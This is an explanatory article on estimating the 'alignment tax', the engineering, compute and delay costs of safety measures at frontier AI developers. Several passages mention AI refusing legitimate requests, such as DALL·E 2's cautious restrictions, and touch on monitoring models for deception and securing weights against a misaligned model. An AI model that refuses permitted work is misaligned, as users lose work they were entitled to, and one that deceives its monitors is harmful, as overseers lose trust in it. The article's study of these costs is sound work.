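# Estimating the engineering cost of safety measures at frontier AI developers

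## What the alignment tax is and the units it can be measured in

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, compared with building an equally capable system without the safety work. Examples include a month of engineers' work on a filter that blocks help with weapons, chip time used for safety tests instead of training the next model, and a three-week delay while a finished model awaits a reviewer's approval. "Alignment" is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. In discussions of cost, the word often covers all safety measures, meaning any work, test, safeguard or restriction that a company adopts to make a model or its use less dangerous.

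Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Any figure for their alignment tax needs a baseline, the version of the model or company without the safety measure. This baseline is usually hypothetical, because developers seldom build the same large model both with and without the measure.

### How a developer builds and runs a model

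Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds a very large body of text through a neural network, a program with billions of numbers called parameters, and gradually adjusts them until the network predicts the next word well. This takes thousands of chips and often months. Safety costs can arise even at this stage if the developer removes dangerous material from the text or adds material to improve the model's later behaviour. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to the ordinary training mix, which requires no new algorithm.

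A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps that OpenAI and others followed for early chat assistants, a procedure commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Staff collect prompts that users might type, people write good answers to them, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and human evaluators judge the result. RLHF makes a model both more useful and less harmful, so part of its cost is a joint cost with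 no unique split between safety and product.

Next, the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves when people try to make it misbehave. The developer then decides who gets access and on what terms, and releases the model. From then on, the developer pays for the chip time each answer takes, plus some more if a safeguard checks each request and answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the cost of training a frontier model, often above $100 million, with the cost of generating each additional page of text, which is close to zero. The developer therefore pays for a pre-release safety test once per model, whereas a safeguard on every answer costs very little each time but adds to the developer's costs for as long as people use the product.

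### From a claim about delay to a "tax"

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of working. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He imagined two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The careful project, he proposed, would need at least 50 percent more time or two years more, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least twelve if the reckless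 project took ten.

This was a judgement, and Yudkowsky argued for it mostly by analogy. Some of the analogies are not about time. He says NASA wrote almost bug-free code for certain projects at 100 times the cost per line, but not how much later the software arrived. He also compares projects that differ in capability, since the reckless one ends with an "unlimited" system and the careful one with a system that is only advanced. His list of where the time would go has held up better than the number: extra parts for monitoring, a separate AI to inspect the first, people who must approve major actions and so become the bottleneck, and longer rounds of testing.

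The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularised the term *alignment tax* in a 2019 talk. Wiktionary lists the talk as the first recorded use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. He saw two ways to respond, which are summarised in the entry on the term at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. One is to pay the tax, which may mean persuading individual developers to accept the cost or helping groups of them accept it together. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving easily aligned kinds of algorithm until they compete with the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

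Paying the alignment tax and reducing it appear differently in a company's accounts. A developer that pays the tax incurs a cost for a particular model. Research to reduce the tax is a cost incurred now, perhaps by a university, to benefit models that do not exist yet. Leike suggests that the whole alignment research community's effort could count as part of the development tax on future AGI, but he would not charge it to today's models, which do not need it.

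The scope of the term "alignment tax" was unsettled from the start. In a comment on the slides for Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". He noted that the main diagram applies the tax only to alignment, and he expected that coping with AI's wider effects would also take extra work, some of it not technical.

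Much of the machine-learning literature has since settled on a narrower meaning, the ability that a model loses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance a model loses when a developer trains it further on safety data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the usefulness lost on harmless questions, relative to the model before safety training. That baseline matters because the study compares languages, and a model may answer badly in a language either because safety training made it too cautious or because it was never good at that language. Neither definition counts engineers' working hours. *Strategic Preemption* describes the tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development, and does not include lost ability. Readers who see a claim that a method has "almost no alignment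 tax" should check which of these meanings it uses.

### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

Leike, who worked at OpenAI on the training he describes, distinguishes three alignment taxes. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one.

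A performance tax can also be expressed as extra computing instead of a test score. Leike proposes measuring how much more computing the aligned model needs when answering to match the baseline's performance. If the developer must generate two answers every time and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100 percent. In his next example, one task in ten needs four attempts, and he puts the tax at 40 percent. That figure mistakenly counts the baseline attempt as extra. By the rule he used in the first example, the tax is three extra attempts on a tenth of the tasks, or 30 percent.

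The performance tax can also be negative. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved the scores of 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on tasks given without worked examples. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. This is a problem for his time-to-deployment tax, which counts from the pretrained model as if the developer could have sold it immediately, though by his own account few customers wanted it. Some of the months he counts would have been needed to make a usable product anyway.

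Daniel Kokotajlo had drawn similar distinctions between ways a system can be competitive in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon, or nearly as soon. The two schemes mostly match, but they put the cost of running a model in different categories.

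| What the safety measure does | Leike's tax | Kokotajlo's competitiveness | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model worse at some task | Performance | Performance | Test score |
| Makes the model dearer to build | Development | Cost | Person-hours, GPU-hours, money |
| Makes each answer dearer | Performance, if the extra computing restores lost ability | Cost | GPU-hours per unit of use |
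| Makes the release later | Time-to-deployment | Date | Days |

They also use different baselines. Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever rivals have built. A developer with a six-month lead could accept a three-month delay for alignment and still be first, while one level with its rivals could lose a market over a few weeks. In one of Kokotajlo's extreme scenarios, the first system past a certain threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, and a rival system twice as capable and half the price loses because it arrives 100 days later. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually across decades, so running costs matter but 100 days hardly do. The three taxes therefore can't be ranked the same way in both scenarios.

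### Hours of work, hours of chips, and days

Three basic units cover most of what a developer spends. A person-hour is one hour of one person's work, and person-months and person-years are larger versions of it. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI work runs on. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert to hours on a common type, such as Nvidia's H100. Calendar time is how much later something happens.

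Suppose a company wants a filter that catches requests for help with weapons, and its engineers propose two ways to build it. The figures are invented. In the first plan, ten people label examples by hand for four 40-hour weeks, or 1,600 person-hours, and training the filter takes 10,000 GPU-hours. In the second, five people work for two weeks, or 400 person-hours, and other AI models label the examples. This takes 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 300 chips running continuously for the two weeks.

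Adding up each plan's hours of work, chip-hours and days doesn't show which plan takes fewer resources, because the total has no meaningful unit. For the first plan, 1,600 hours of work, 10,000 chip-hours and 28 days add up to 11,628. If the 28 days are written as 672 hours, the total becomes 12,272, though the plan is the same.

 Prices make the addition possible. At $150 for a person-hour and $2 for a GPU-hour, each plan comes to exactly $260,000.

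The two plans now have the same dollar total, but they place different demands on the people carrying them out. A safety team with only five engineers would need eight weeks for the first plan, even if the work divides perfectly. A company whose chips are all busy with a training run would have to take 300 of them off that run to carry out the second. Neither problem shows up in the dollar total, which is calculated as if the company could always get more engineers and chips at the listed price. The total also depends on chip prices. If chips go up to $3 an hour, the first plan costs $270,000 and the second $360,000, even though the work is the same.

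Delay has to be priced separately. If each week's delay to the release costs the company $100,000, the first plan rises from $260,000 to $660,000 and the second to $460,000. These totals apply only if the filter is the last thing holding up the release. If another task would have held it up for a month anyway, the filter adds no delay, but it still takes the same number of person-hours and GPU-hours. A company also can't always shorten the delay by adding engineers, because nobody can train a reward model before the comparisons exist.

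Percentages can mislead in much the same way. In a hypothetical case from Leike, alignment work would cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget before tax. A 1,000 percent tax on that work would raise its cost to only 11 percent of the budget.

Canale's definition is strict enough to prevent most of these confusions. The "alignment burden" is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Canale keeps the word "tax" for the capability lost in the process. Once the resource, method, starting point and target are stated, one can sensibly ask how large the burden is at a frontier developer, and whether an estimate made at one developer holds at another.

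Estimates made for one model or company may not apply to others. Leike, whose rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, thought that most of this cost did not depend on model size. Canale's measurements, which cover only computing on small and medium-sized open models, are more mixed. For one set of text classifiers, the computing needed to keep attacks below a 10 percent success rate grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Correcting false answers in a different family of models took about the same amount of computing at every size. Canale does not extend either result to frontier models, but the effect of model size differed with the risk and the method, even without any differences between companies.

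## Which costs count as safety costs

Estimating the alignment tax means subtracting the cost of a baseline system from the cost of the system with the safety measure. The result is correct only if the baseline exists, at least in principle, its cost can be determined, and the difference between the two costs is due entirely to safety.

### A cost found by subtraction

For a safety measure added late in training, the baseline is the model saved before the safety step, and the developer runs the same tests on both versions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a later baseline, a model that has already learned to reason through problems step by step.

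The choice of baseline can change whether the measured safety tax is positive or negative. Suppose a pretrained model scores 40 on a mathematics test, reasoning training raises the score to 70, and safety training lowers it to 62. The tax is 8 points relative to the reasoning model but minus 22 relative to the pretrained model, because the second figure includes the 30-point gain from reasoning training.

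Often there is no earlier version of the model without the safety measure to compare against. A developer that removes dangerous material from its pretraining text would have to pay for a second large training run to get one. It is even harder to picture a whole company without safety work, since it might have hired different people and sold different products. The best approach is to narrow the question by considering one measure at a time, or by training two small models, one with the measure and one without. That gives a real comparison, though small models can mislead, since RLHF made only the smaller models less capable.

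Even after defining the baseline, a developer can't measure its cost directly, because timesheets don't record the hours people would have worked without the safety measure. But most of that cost cancels out when the developer subtracts it from the actual cost, so they can count just the tasks that the measure added. This works well for a weapons filter with its own team, but it misses costs that never appear as tasks, such as time engineers spend waiting for a reviewer's approval, or time lost because safety rules forbid a faster way of working.

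The last premise, that safety caused the gap, is the easiest to assume without noticing. *SAVeR$^2$* builds it into the definition of the tax, which counts any drop in reasoning after safety training. Yet further training of almost any kind can make a model worse at things it used to do well. A fairer test would train a third copy of the model for just as long on harmless, unrelated examples and count only the safety-trained model's additional drop in reasoning. The choice of safety data also matters. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a dataset called DirectRefusal restored more of a reasoning model's safety than SafeChain did, but reduced its reasoning accuracy more. Each result measures the effect of one method, not of safety training in general.

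### Spending that serves safety and the product

Human-feedback training improves both safety and product quality, so much of its cost cannot be attributed to either alone. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. A product team with no interest in safety would have paid for that improvement. The same training also made models less harmful.

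A hypothetical budget shows how much the estimated cost of safety depends on the rule for dividing shared costs. A developer spends $500 million on a model, including $40 million on human-feedback training. Of that $40 million, $30 million pays for engineers, software and chips that the training needs regardless of what the human raters judge. The other $10 million pays the raters, with $7 million for comparing answers on helpfulness and $3 million for comparing them on harm. The developer also spends $20 million to protect the model's parameters from theft. It would have spent $16 million of this anyway to keep out competitors, while its security chief estimates that safety accounts for half the purpose of the work. A weapons filter and dangerous-capability tests serve only safety.

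| Item, in $ million | Count all of it | Count only what the company would otherwise have skipped | Split by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | 40 | 3 | 12 |
| Security for the model's parameters | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Weapons filter | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 17 | 32 |
| Share of the $500 million | 14% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The totals differ by a factor of four, although no one disputes the invoices. Most of the disagreement is about the $30 million of shared cost in human-feedback training. The company would save $3 million on harm comparisons if it dropped harm reduction as a goal, or $7 million if it dropped only helpfulness, but the shared cost serves both purposes. Splitting by purpose assigns 30 percent of the shared cost to safety because 30 percent of the spending on comparisons concerned harm, which brings safety's total for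 the training to $12 million. Splitting the shared cost equally would bring that total to $18 million and is just as justified.

Counting everything is the easiest rule to audit, and it gives an upper limit on safety costs. But if the product department used the same rule, the two departments would together report more than the company spent. Counting only what the company would otherwise have skipped comes closest to the definition of the alignment tax as an extra cost, and it gives the figure that matters to an executive deciding whether to drop a measure. However, that figure depends on what the company says it would have done. Splitting costs by purpose is easier to do from ordinary records, which is probably its main attraction, but the result depends on how staff label their work.

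### The case for a negative tax

If human-feedback training made models easier to sell, its net cost may have been below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) builds on this idea. It quotes a wiki entry in which the best outcome is "No Tax", meaning that alignment does not reduce performance, and proposes a better one, in which alignment makes a system more capable. It notes that GPT-4 is both safer and far more useful than the version without this training. All the major laboratories adopted the method, including some that, according to the post, hardly seem to care about alignment. Those companies would not have chosen to adopt it if it made their models perform worse.

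One commenter replied that the minimum safety cost is still zero. A developer could tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and the model would probably be just as useful. It might even be more useful, since users complain about refusals. The commenter also gave the example of an AI agent that checks the likely consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, so the safety part has a small positive cost. The commenter conceded that building a model could be cheaper with safety left in, because raters without special instructions will probably judge ethics and helpfulness together, and separating the two takes work.

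The post's defenders answered that some techniques inherently improve both, and they still count human-feedback training among them. Much of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Human-feedback training has a negative tax compared with a pretrained model, but the tax is more likely zero or slightly positive compared with training for helpfulness alone. The second comparison seems better because a developer could sell a model trained only to be helpful, whereas few customers wanted the pretrained one.

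Another commenter asked what else the money could buy. Suppose $10 million of alignment work raises a model's score by 2 points, and the same sum spent on ordinary capability research would raise it by 5. The alignment work then leaves the model 3 points below where it could have been, even though its score rose. The reply was that alignment techniques may sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability. If so, a profit-seeking developer would fund them anyway, and the extra cost of safety would be zero.

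The published formulas also differ on whether gains offset losses. If a score rises from 70 to 74 after safety training, the subtraction in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* gives a tax of minus 4, while *SAVeR$^2$* counts only drops and gives zero. If one model gains 4 points and another loses 4, the average tax is zero by the first formula and 2 points by the second.

Evidence from reasoning models suggests that the tax is not always negative. *Safety Tax* found that safety training lowered reasoning accuracy across three benchmarks. It describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but only for the sequence it studied, in which safety training follows reasoning training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of work on evaluation and safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems right, since the tax has been positive or negative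 depending on the model and the method. It may also change over time. A third commenter on the 2024 post noted that alignment work could improve today's products on average while a safe version of some far more powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

Work that benefits the developer does not necessarily benefit safety. A comment under *how to talk about reasons why agi might not be near* quotes a guess that research on human feedback removed an obstacle to selling AI and so attracted a great deal of investment. A developer can count the income from a more capable model against the cost of safety work, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly would consider that model a harm.

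### Sorting work by its effect or by its purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses a much stricter rule for sorting spending because it aims to slow AI down. It proposes that developers publish audited figures for how they use their chips, and then move compute away from making AI more capable. It classifies compute as "capabilities" compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also improves safety. The category covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these.

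All the chip time for human-feedback training would therefore count as capabilities compute, which is the reverse of the first column in the table. Read literally, the rule might even apply to the compute a developer uses to filter weapons material out of its training text, if the filtering also happened to improve the model.

Another approach sorts costs by purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm, including alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. A project in one of these fields counts as safety research even if its results later help someone train a stronger model.

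*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that outsiders can detect and count computing more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's economic model of a developer under regulation, committing early to a fixed safety share costs little unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

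*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives reasons to prefer a rule that plainly undercounts safety. If a law limited capabilities compute, companies would have a motive to relabel capabilities work as something else. The simplest defence would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then the company could not put its remaining computing into safety. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower rule that still errs on the strict side, because they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work through. If work is still hard to classify under that rule, they suggest dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities".

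These reasons are good ones for a speed limit but weaker for a cost estimate, because someone who wants to know what safety costs has no reason to prefer an error in one direction. The leftover category also doesn't measure safety. Dean and Larsen's "non-capabilities" research is any research with little effect on capabilities, and Westover and Sheffield would also leave some narrow product development out of the capabilities total. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on chips but would be a serious mistake in a count of person-hours, since a lawyer who spends a year on a company's safety policy uses almost no GPU-hours.

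The threshold for effects on capabilities is unsettled. Dean and Larsen's main rule asks whether work has "any" positive effect, but they define non-capabilities research by "minimal" effects and safety-related internal use of models by the absence of "significant" ones. A project that makes training 0.1 percent more efficient could fall on either side. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult, and in the copy on the AI Futures Project's blog they write that they are not very confident in any given detail. For cost estimates, the most useful disclosure would probably classify the same week's work both by purpose and by effect, and show which projects were classified differently.

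### Building a measure once and using it many times

Even after a developer has decided which costs count as safety costs, the cost per model depends on how many models share the same safety work. Suppose a set of dangerous-capability tests takes 6,000 person-hours to build and 500 to run on each new model. If the company releases one model, the tests take 6,500 person-hours per model on average. If it releases ten, the average falls to 1,100. The marginal cost of testing one more model is 500 person-hours in both cases.

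Multiplying the average cost of testing a model by the number of models tested gives the total cost so far. The marginal cost is what the company would save by not testing the next model. This includes the cost of repeat tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that developers' policies typically schedule tests during training, before release and after release.

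Leike describes a cost that fell as OpenAI reused earlier work. Taking GPT-3 through the whole human-feedback process took about nine months. Later, with existing code and data, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three. But he warns against projecting this trend forward, because developers will have to build new techniques once models do tasks that people struggle to judge, which will raise costs again. He also suggests that larger models, which cost more to develop, justify bigger alignment teams. Spending could then rise with model size even where the technical work does not.

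Inventing a safety method costs more than applying it, and different organisations may pay for each. The inventor pays for failed attempts as well as the one that worked. A company that adopts the published method pays to fit it into its own training and accepts any loss of capability in its model. *Alignment Pretraining* measures the safety tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much general capability the model loses, which excludes the inventor's research. This measure is sensible for predicting whether companies will adopt a technique, but as an estimate of a developer's total safety spending it omits the research budget, which might be most of the total. Spreading the research cost across every model that benefits would be fairer, but when the money is spent, nobody knows how many models will benefit.

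### Hard cases

Information security can be both an ordinary business expense and a safety cost. Any company protects its most valuable property, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the security of model parameters among the interventions that could block a misaligned model, along with isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. Code review has the same overlap, since most software companies do it anyway. The table's middle column handles this fairly well by counting only protection beyond what a company would buy to keep out thieves, though it is difficult to find a company that can honestly say how much of its security spending that is.

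Dangerous-capability tests may also serve commercial purposes, though they seem a clearer case of safety work and the invented budget assigned their whole cost to safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber skills and AI research among the abilities that developers need to draw out of a model and assess. A company may want to know about both in order to sell the model. A better way of drawing out a hidden ability can also make the model more useful, which would move the work into Dean and Larsen's capabilities category. The Consensus notes that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing them, could be sensitive to share.

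An interpretability tool can change category after the company has paid for it. Suppose a safety team builds one in January to look for signs of deception, and in June the engineers who train new models start using it to find bugs. The January work still counts as safety work if costs are classified by purpose, but someone has to reclassify it if they are classified by effect. A log of use can help divide the running costs. If safety staff account for 1,000 of the tool's 4,000 hours of use, a quarter of the running costs can be counted as safety costs. But no one can tell from the log whether the engineers would have built the tool for debugging anyway.

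Refusal training may cost less in staff time and compute than in legitimate requests refused, which hurts users and also the developer if those users leave. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions made some legitimate uses harder. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though he points out that the products also differed in other ways. Some refusals also protect the company's reputation. A developer with no concern for safety might still train its model not to insult customers, so comparing against a model with no refusals would overstate the cost of safety.

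A legal requirement can make a safeguard's cost seem to disappear. If the law requires the $6 million weapons filter, the company would have to build it whatever its own views, so the middle column would show zero, even though the filter still takes the same engineers and chips. The alignment tax is measured against the model without the filter, regardless of who required it, so it stays at $6 million. The cost of the law itself is $6 million for a company that had no filter, and close to nothing for one that already ran the same filter by choice and would have kept it.

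## Counting the person-hours

A company can estimate how many hours its people spent on a safety measure from time records, project logs, or the team's size multiplied by its working hours. Outsiders usually have none of this data and may have to infer effort from what the company publishes. All of these methods apply to finished work, unlike the burden-hour estimates that governments publish for proposed rules.

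### Time records and project logs

The most direct method is to have staff record their hours against a project code, as lawyers do, and add them up. The total is only as accurate as the entries. An engineer who fills in the whole week on Friday has to remember how much of Tuesday went to the weapons filter and how much to a bug that also affected the filter. A salaried researcher who works 55 hours may enter the standard 40, which leaves out 27 percent of the work.

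AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have recently made person-hours harder to count. In a February update to its research on how much AI tools speed up software developers, METR (2026) called its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents from 9 a.m. to noon has worked three hours, but separate timers for the three tasks could record a total of nine. More developers were also refusing to take part in the research because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, since those developers may be the ones who gain most from AI.

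Project logs don't rely on memory or require anyone to fill in a form, because code changes, tickets and documents accumulate as people work. But they record output, and an afternoon spent deciding not to build something leaves almost no trace. To convert this output into hours, an analyst has to assume a rate, such as lines of code per hour, and AI has made old rates useless. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level. At the old rate, an analyst would count one engineer's eight-hour day as 64 hours.

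Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A July note from METR (2026) suggests possible reasons. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before. Such code is worth perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Some researchers may also enjoy producing code this way.

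### Team size, hours and the share spent on safety

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people by the hours each works and by the share of those hours spent on safety. One recent safety exercise has public staffing figures. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up work at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's staff on the project equalled about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 person-hours at 40 hours a week. That figure excludes the time of the Anthropic employees who gave about fifteen interviews, and of whoever gathered the data and decided what to redact.

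Most of the uncertainty in an estimate for a whole developer comes from the share of time that staff spend on safety. A hypothetical company has 150 people on safety teams, who each work 1,800 hours a year and spend 80 percent of that time on safety, contributing 216,000 person-hours. Its 2,000 other technical staff spend 5 percent of their time on safety, mostly fixing problems that the safety teams find, which adds 180,000. A count of safety staff would therefore miss nearly half the labour. Few people could say whether they spend 2 or 5 percent of their year on safety, but if the true share for the other staff is 2 percent, their contribution falls to 72,000 hours.

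Companies usually have to ask staff for that share, and surveys of this kind have a poor record. In a May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the company's survey of how staff used its model. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A survey about time spent on safety would also need a definition of safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering on October 26, gives the company's public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". An employee could fairly say that almost any job there serves that purpose.

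Current first-hand counts of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to find, so outsiders estimating safety labour have to guess both how many people work on safety and what share of their time they spend on it. Share-offering documents normally give total headcount and research and development spending, but these figures only set an upper limit on safety labour. Research spending also covers chips. If a company spends $10 billion on research and 70 percent of it goes on computing, dividing the full sum by a labour cost of $150 an hour gives about 67 million person-hours. The remaining $3 billion would pay for only 20 million, and most of those hours might have nothing to do with safety.

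Better data exist inside the companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's team reviewed staffing data and employee surveys at Anthropic. The publishers of an index that grades developers on safety could help by asking each developer the same staffing question, provided they also specified which jobs count. Otherwise one company might include its lawyers and security engineers while another counted only alignment researchers.

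### Counting publications

Without staffing data, an outsider can look at what a company's researchers publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for three developers, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini Flash 3 model estimated from each title alone the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely an item published at a given time was to be about safety.

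The share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised the author. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, but the data don't establish this. As the author also says, Anthropic's safety work may have held steady while its product teams began to publish more. Anthropic also posts much of its alignment research on a separate site, which the count seems to have missed.

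Safety's share of a company's papers can differ widely from its share of research hours. A hypothetical company has 100 researchers, 20 of them on safety. The safety researchers publish ten papers a year, and the other 80 also publish ten because the company keeps most of its capability work secret. Safety therefore makes up half the papers but a fifth of the labour. The next year, the company publishes 30 capability papers to advertise its products, and the safety researchers again publish ten. Safety's share of papers falls from 50 to 25 percent, though the same 20 people work on it.

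The analysis counts every publication equally, which its author calls its biggest fault. A short blog post and a two-year project each count once. Failed projects don't count at all, and routine work such as running dangerous-capability tests counts only if someone writes it up. Google DeepMind's index is a fuller record than a company blog, and the author thinks its safety share is closer to the true share of researchers' time. But the index also includes a lot of work on scientific applications, which lowers the safety share without reflecting how the company staffs its main language models.

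### What people cost in the InstructGPT project

Leike's rough guess that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 is still useful, although the model is now old, because estimates from people who worked on a project are rare. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he lists the code for human-feedback training, hiring and managing the people who labelled answers, computing, and researchers' effort, but he doesn't divide the total between people and computing.

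Leike says that improving the alignment of a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. This gives a way to estimate computing's share of the cost, because training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same examples takes roughly ten times the chip time. If computing is a fraction *c* of the cost and other costs stay the same, a model ten times larger would cost (1 − *c*) + 10*c*, or 1 + 9*c*, times as much to align. If computing made up half the cost, the larger model would cost 5.5 times as much, far more than a similar amount. The increase would be less than 50 percent only if computing made up less than about 6 percent of the total.

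This inference depends on how literally one takes "similar", since Leike may have had only human effort in mind. Still, his view that most of the cost didn't depend on model size suggests by itself that computing was less than half of it, so measuring the tax in GPU-hours alone would have missed most of it. If the tighter limit is right, the computing for alignment came to at most about 1 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and people accounted for nearly all the rest of the tax.

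Converting the guess into person-hours also requires the cost of GPT-3 and the pay of the people involved. As an illustration, assume that InstructGPT's labour cost $1 million. If all of it went to researchers at $150 an hour, it paid for about 6,700 hours. If half went to labellers at $20 an hour and half to researchers, it paid for about 28,300 hours, of which researchers worked only about 3,300. A manager who mistook that total for researcher hours would plan for more than eight times as many as the project used.

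Even a perfect count would soon have been out of date, because OpenAI quickly became much faster by reusing code and data. AI agents have since changed which parts of such a project need people.

### When AI leads the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that its model Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 tasks, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude evaluator judged how automated it was.

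The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the task from high-level instructions and a person supervises. Claude did none of the tasks fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on over 90 percent of the work. In February, it had led less than 1 percent of the work.

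The 26 percent figure does not measure the fraction of person-hours saved, because a person still supervises the work that Claude leads, and some of that work may not have existed before. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AIs changes which work a company does. Suppose a safety team used to spend 900 hours a year testing a model for three kinds of failure. Agents cut the time for each kind from 300 hours to 100, so the team decides to test for twelve. It now spends 1,200 hours a year, 300 more than before, even though each test takes less time.

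The figure also covers all of Anthropic's research and development, and the share for safety alone could be quite different. The company's compute use is a poor guide to safety effort too. Safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one July week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training.

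METR concluded in its autumn assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the main measurement, based on an in-house index of many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

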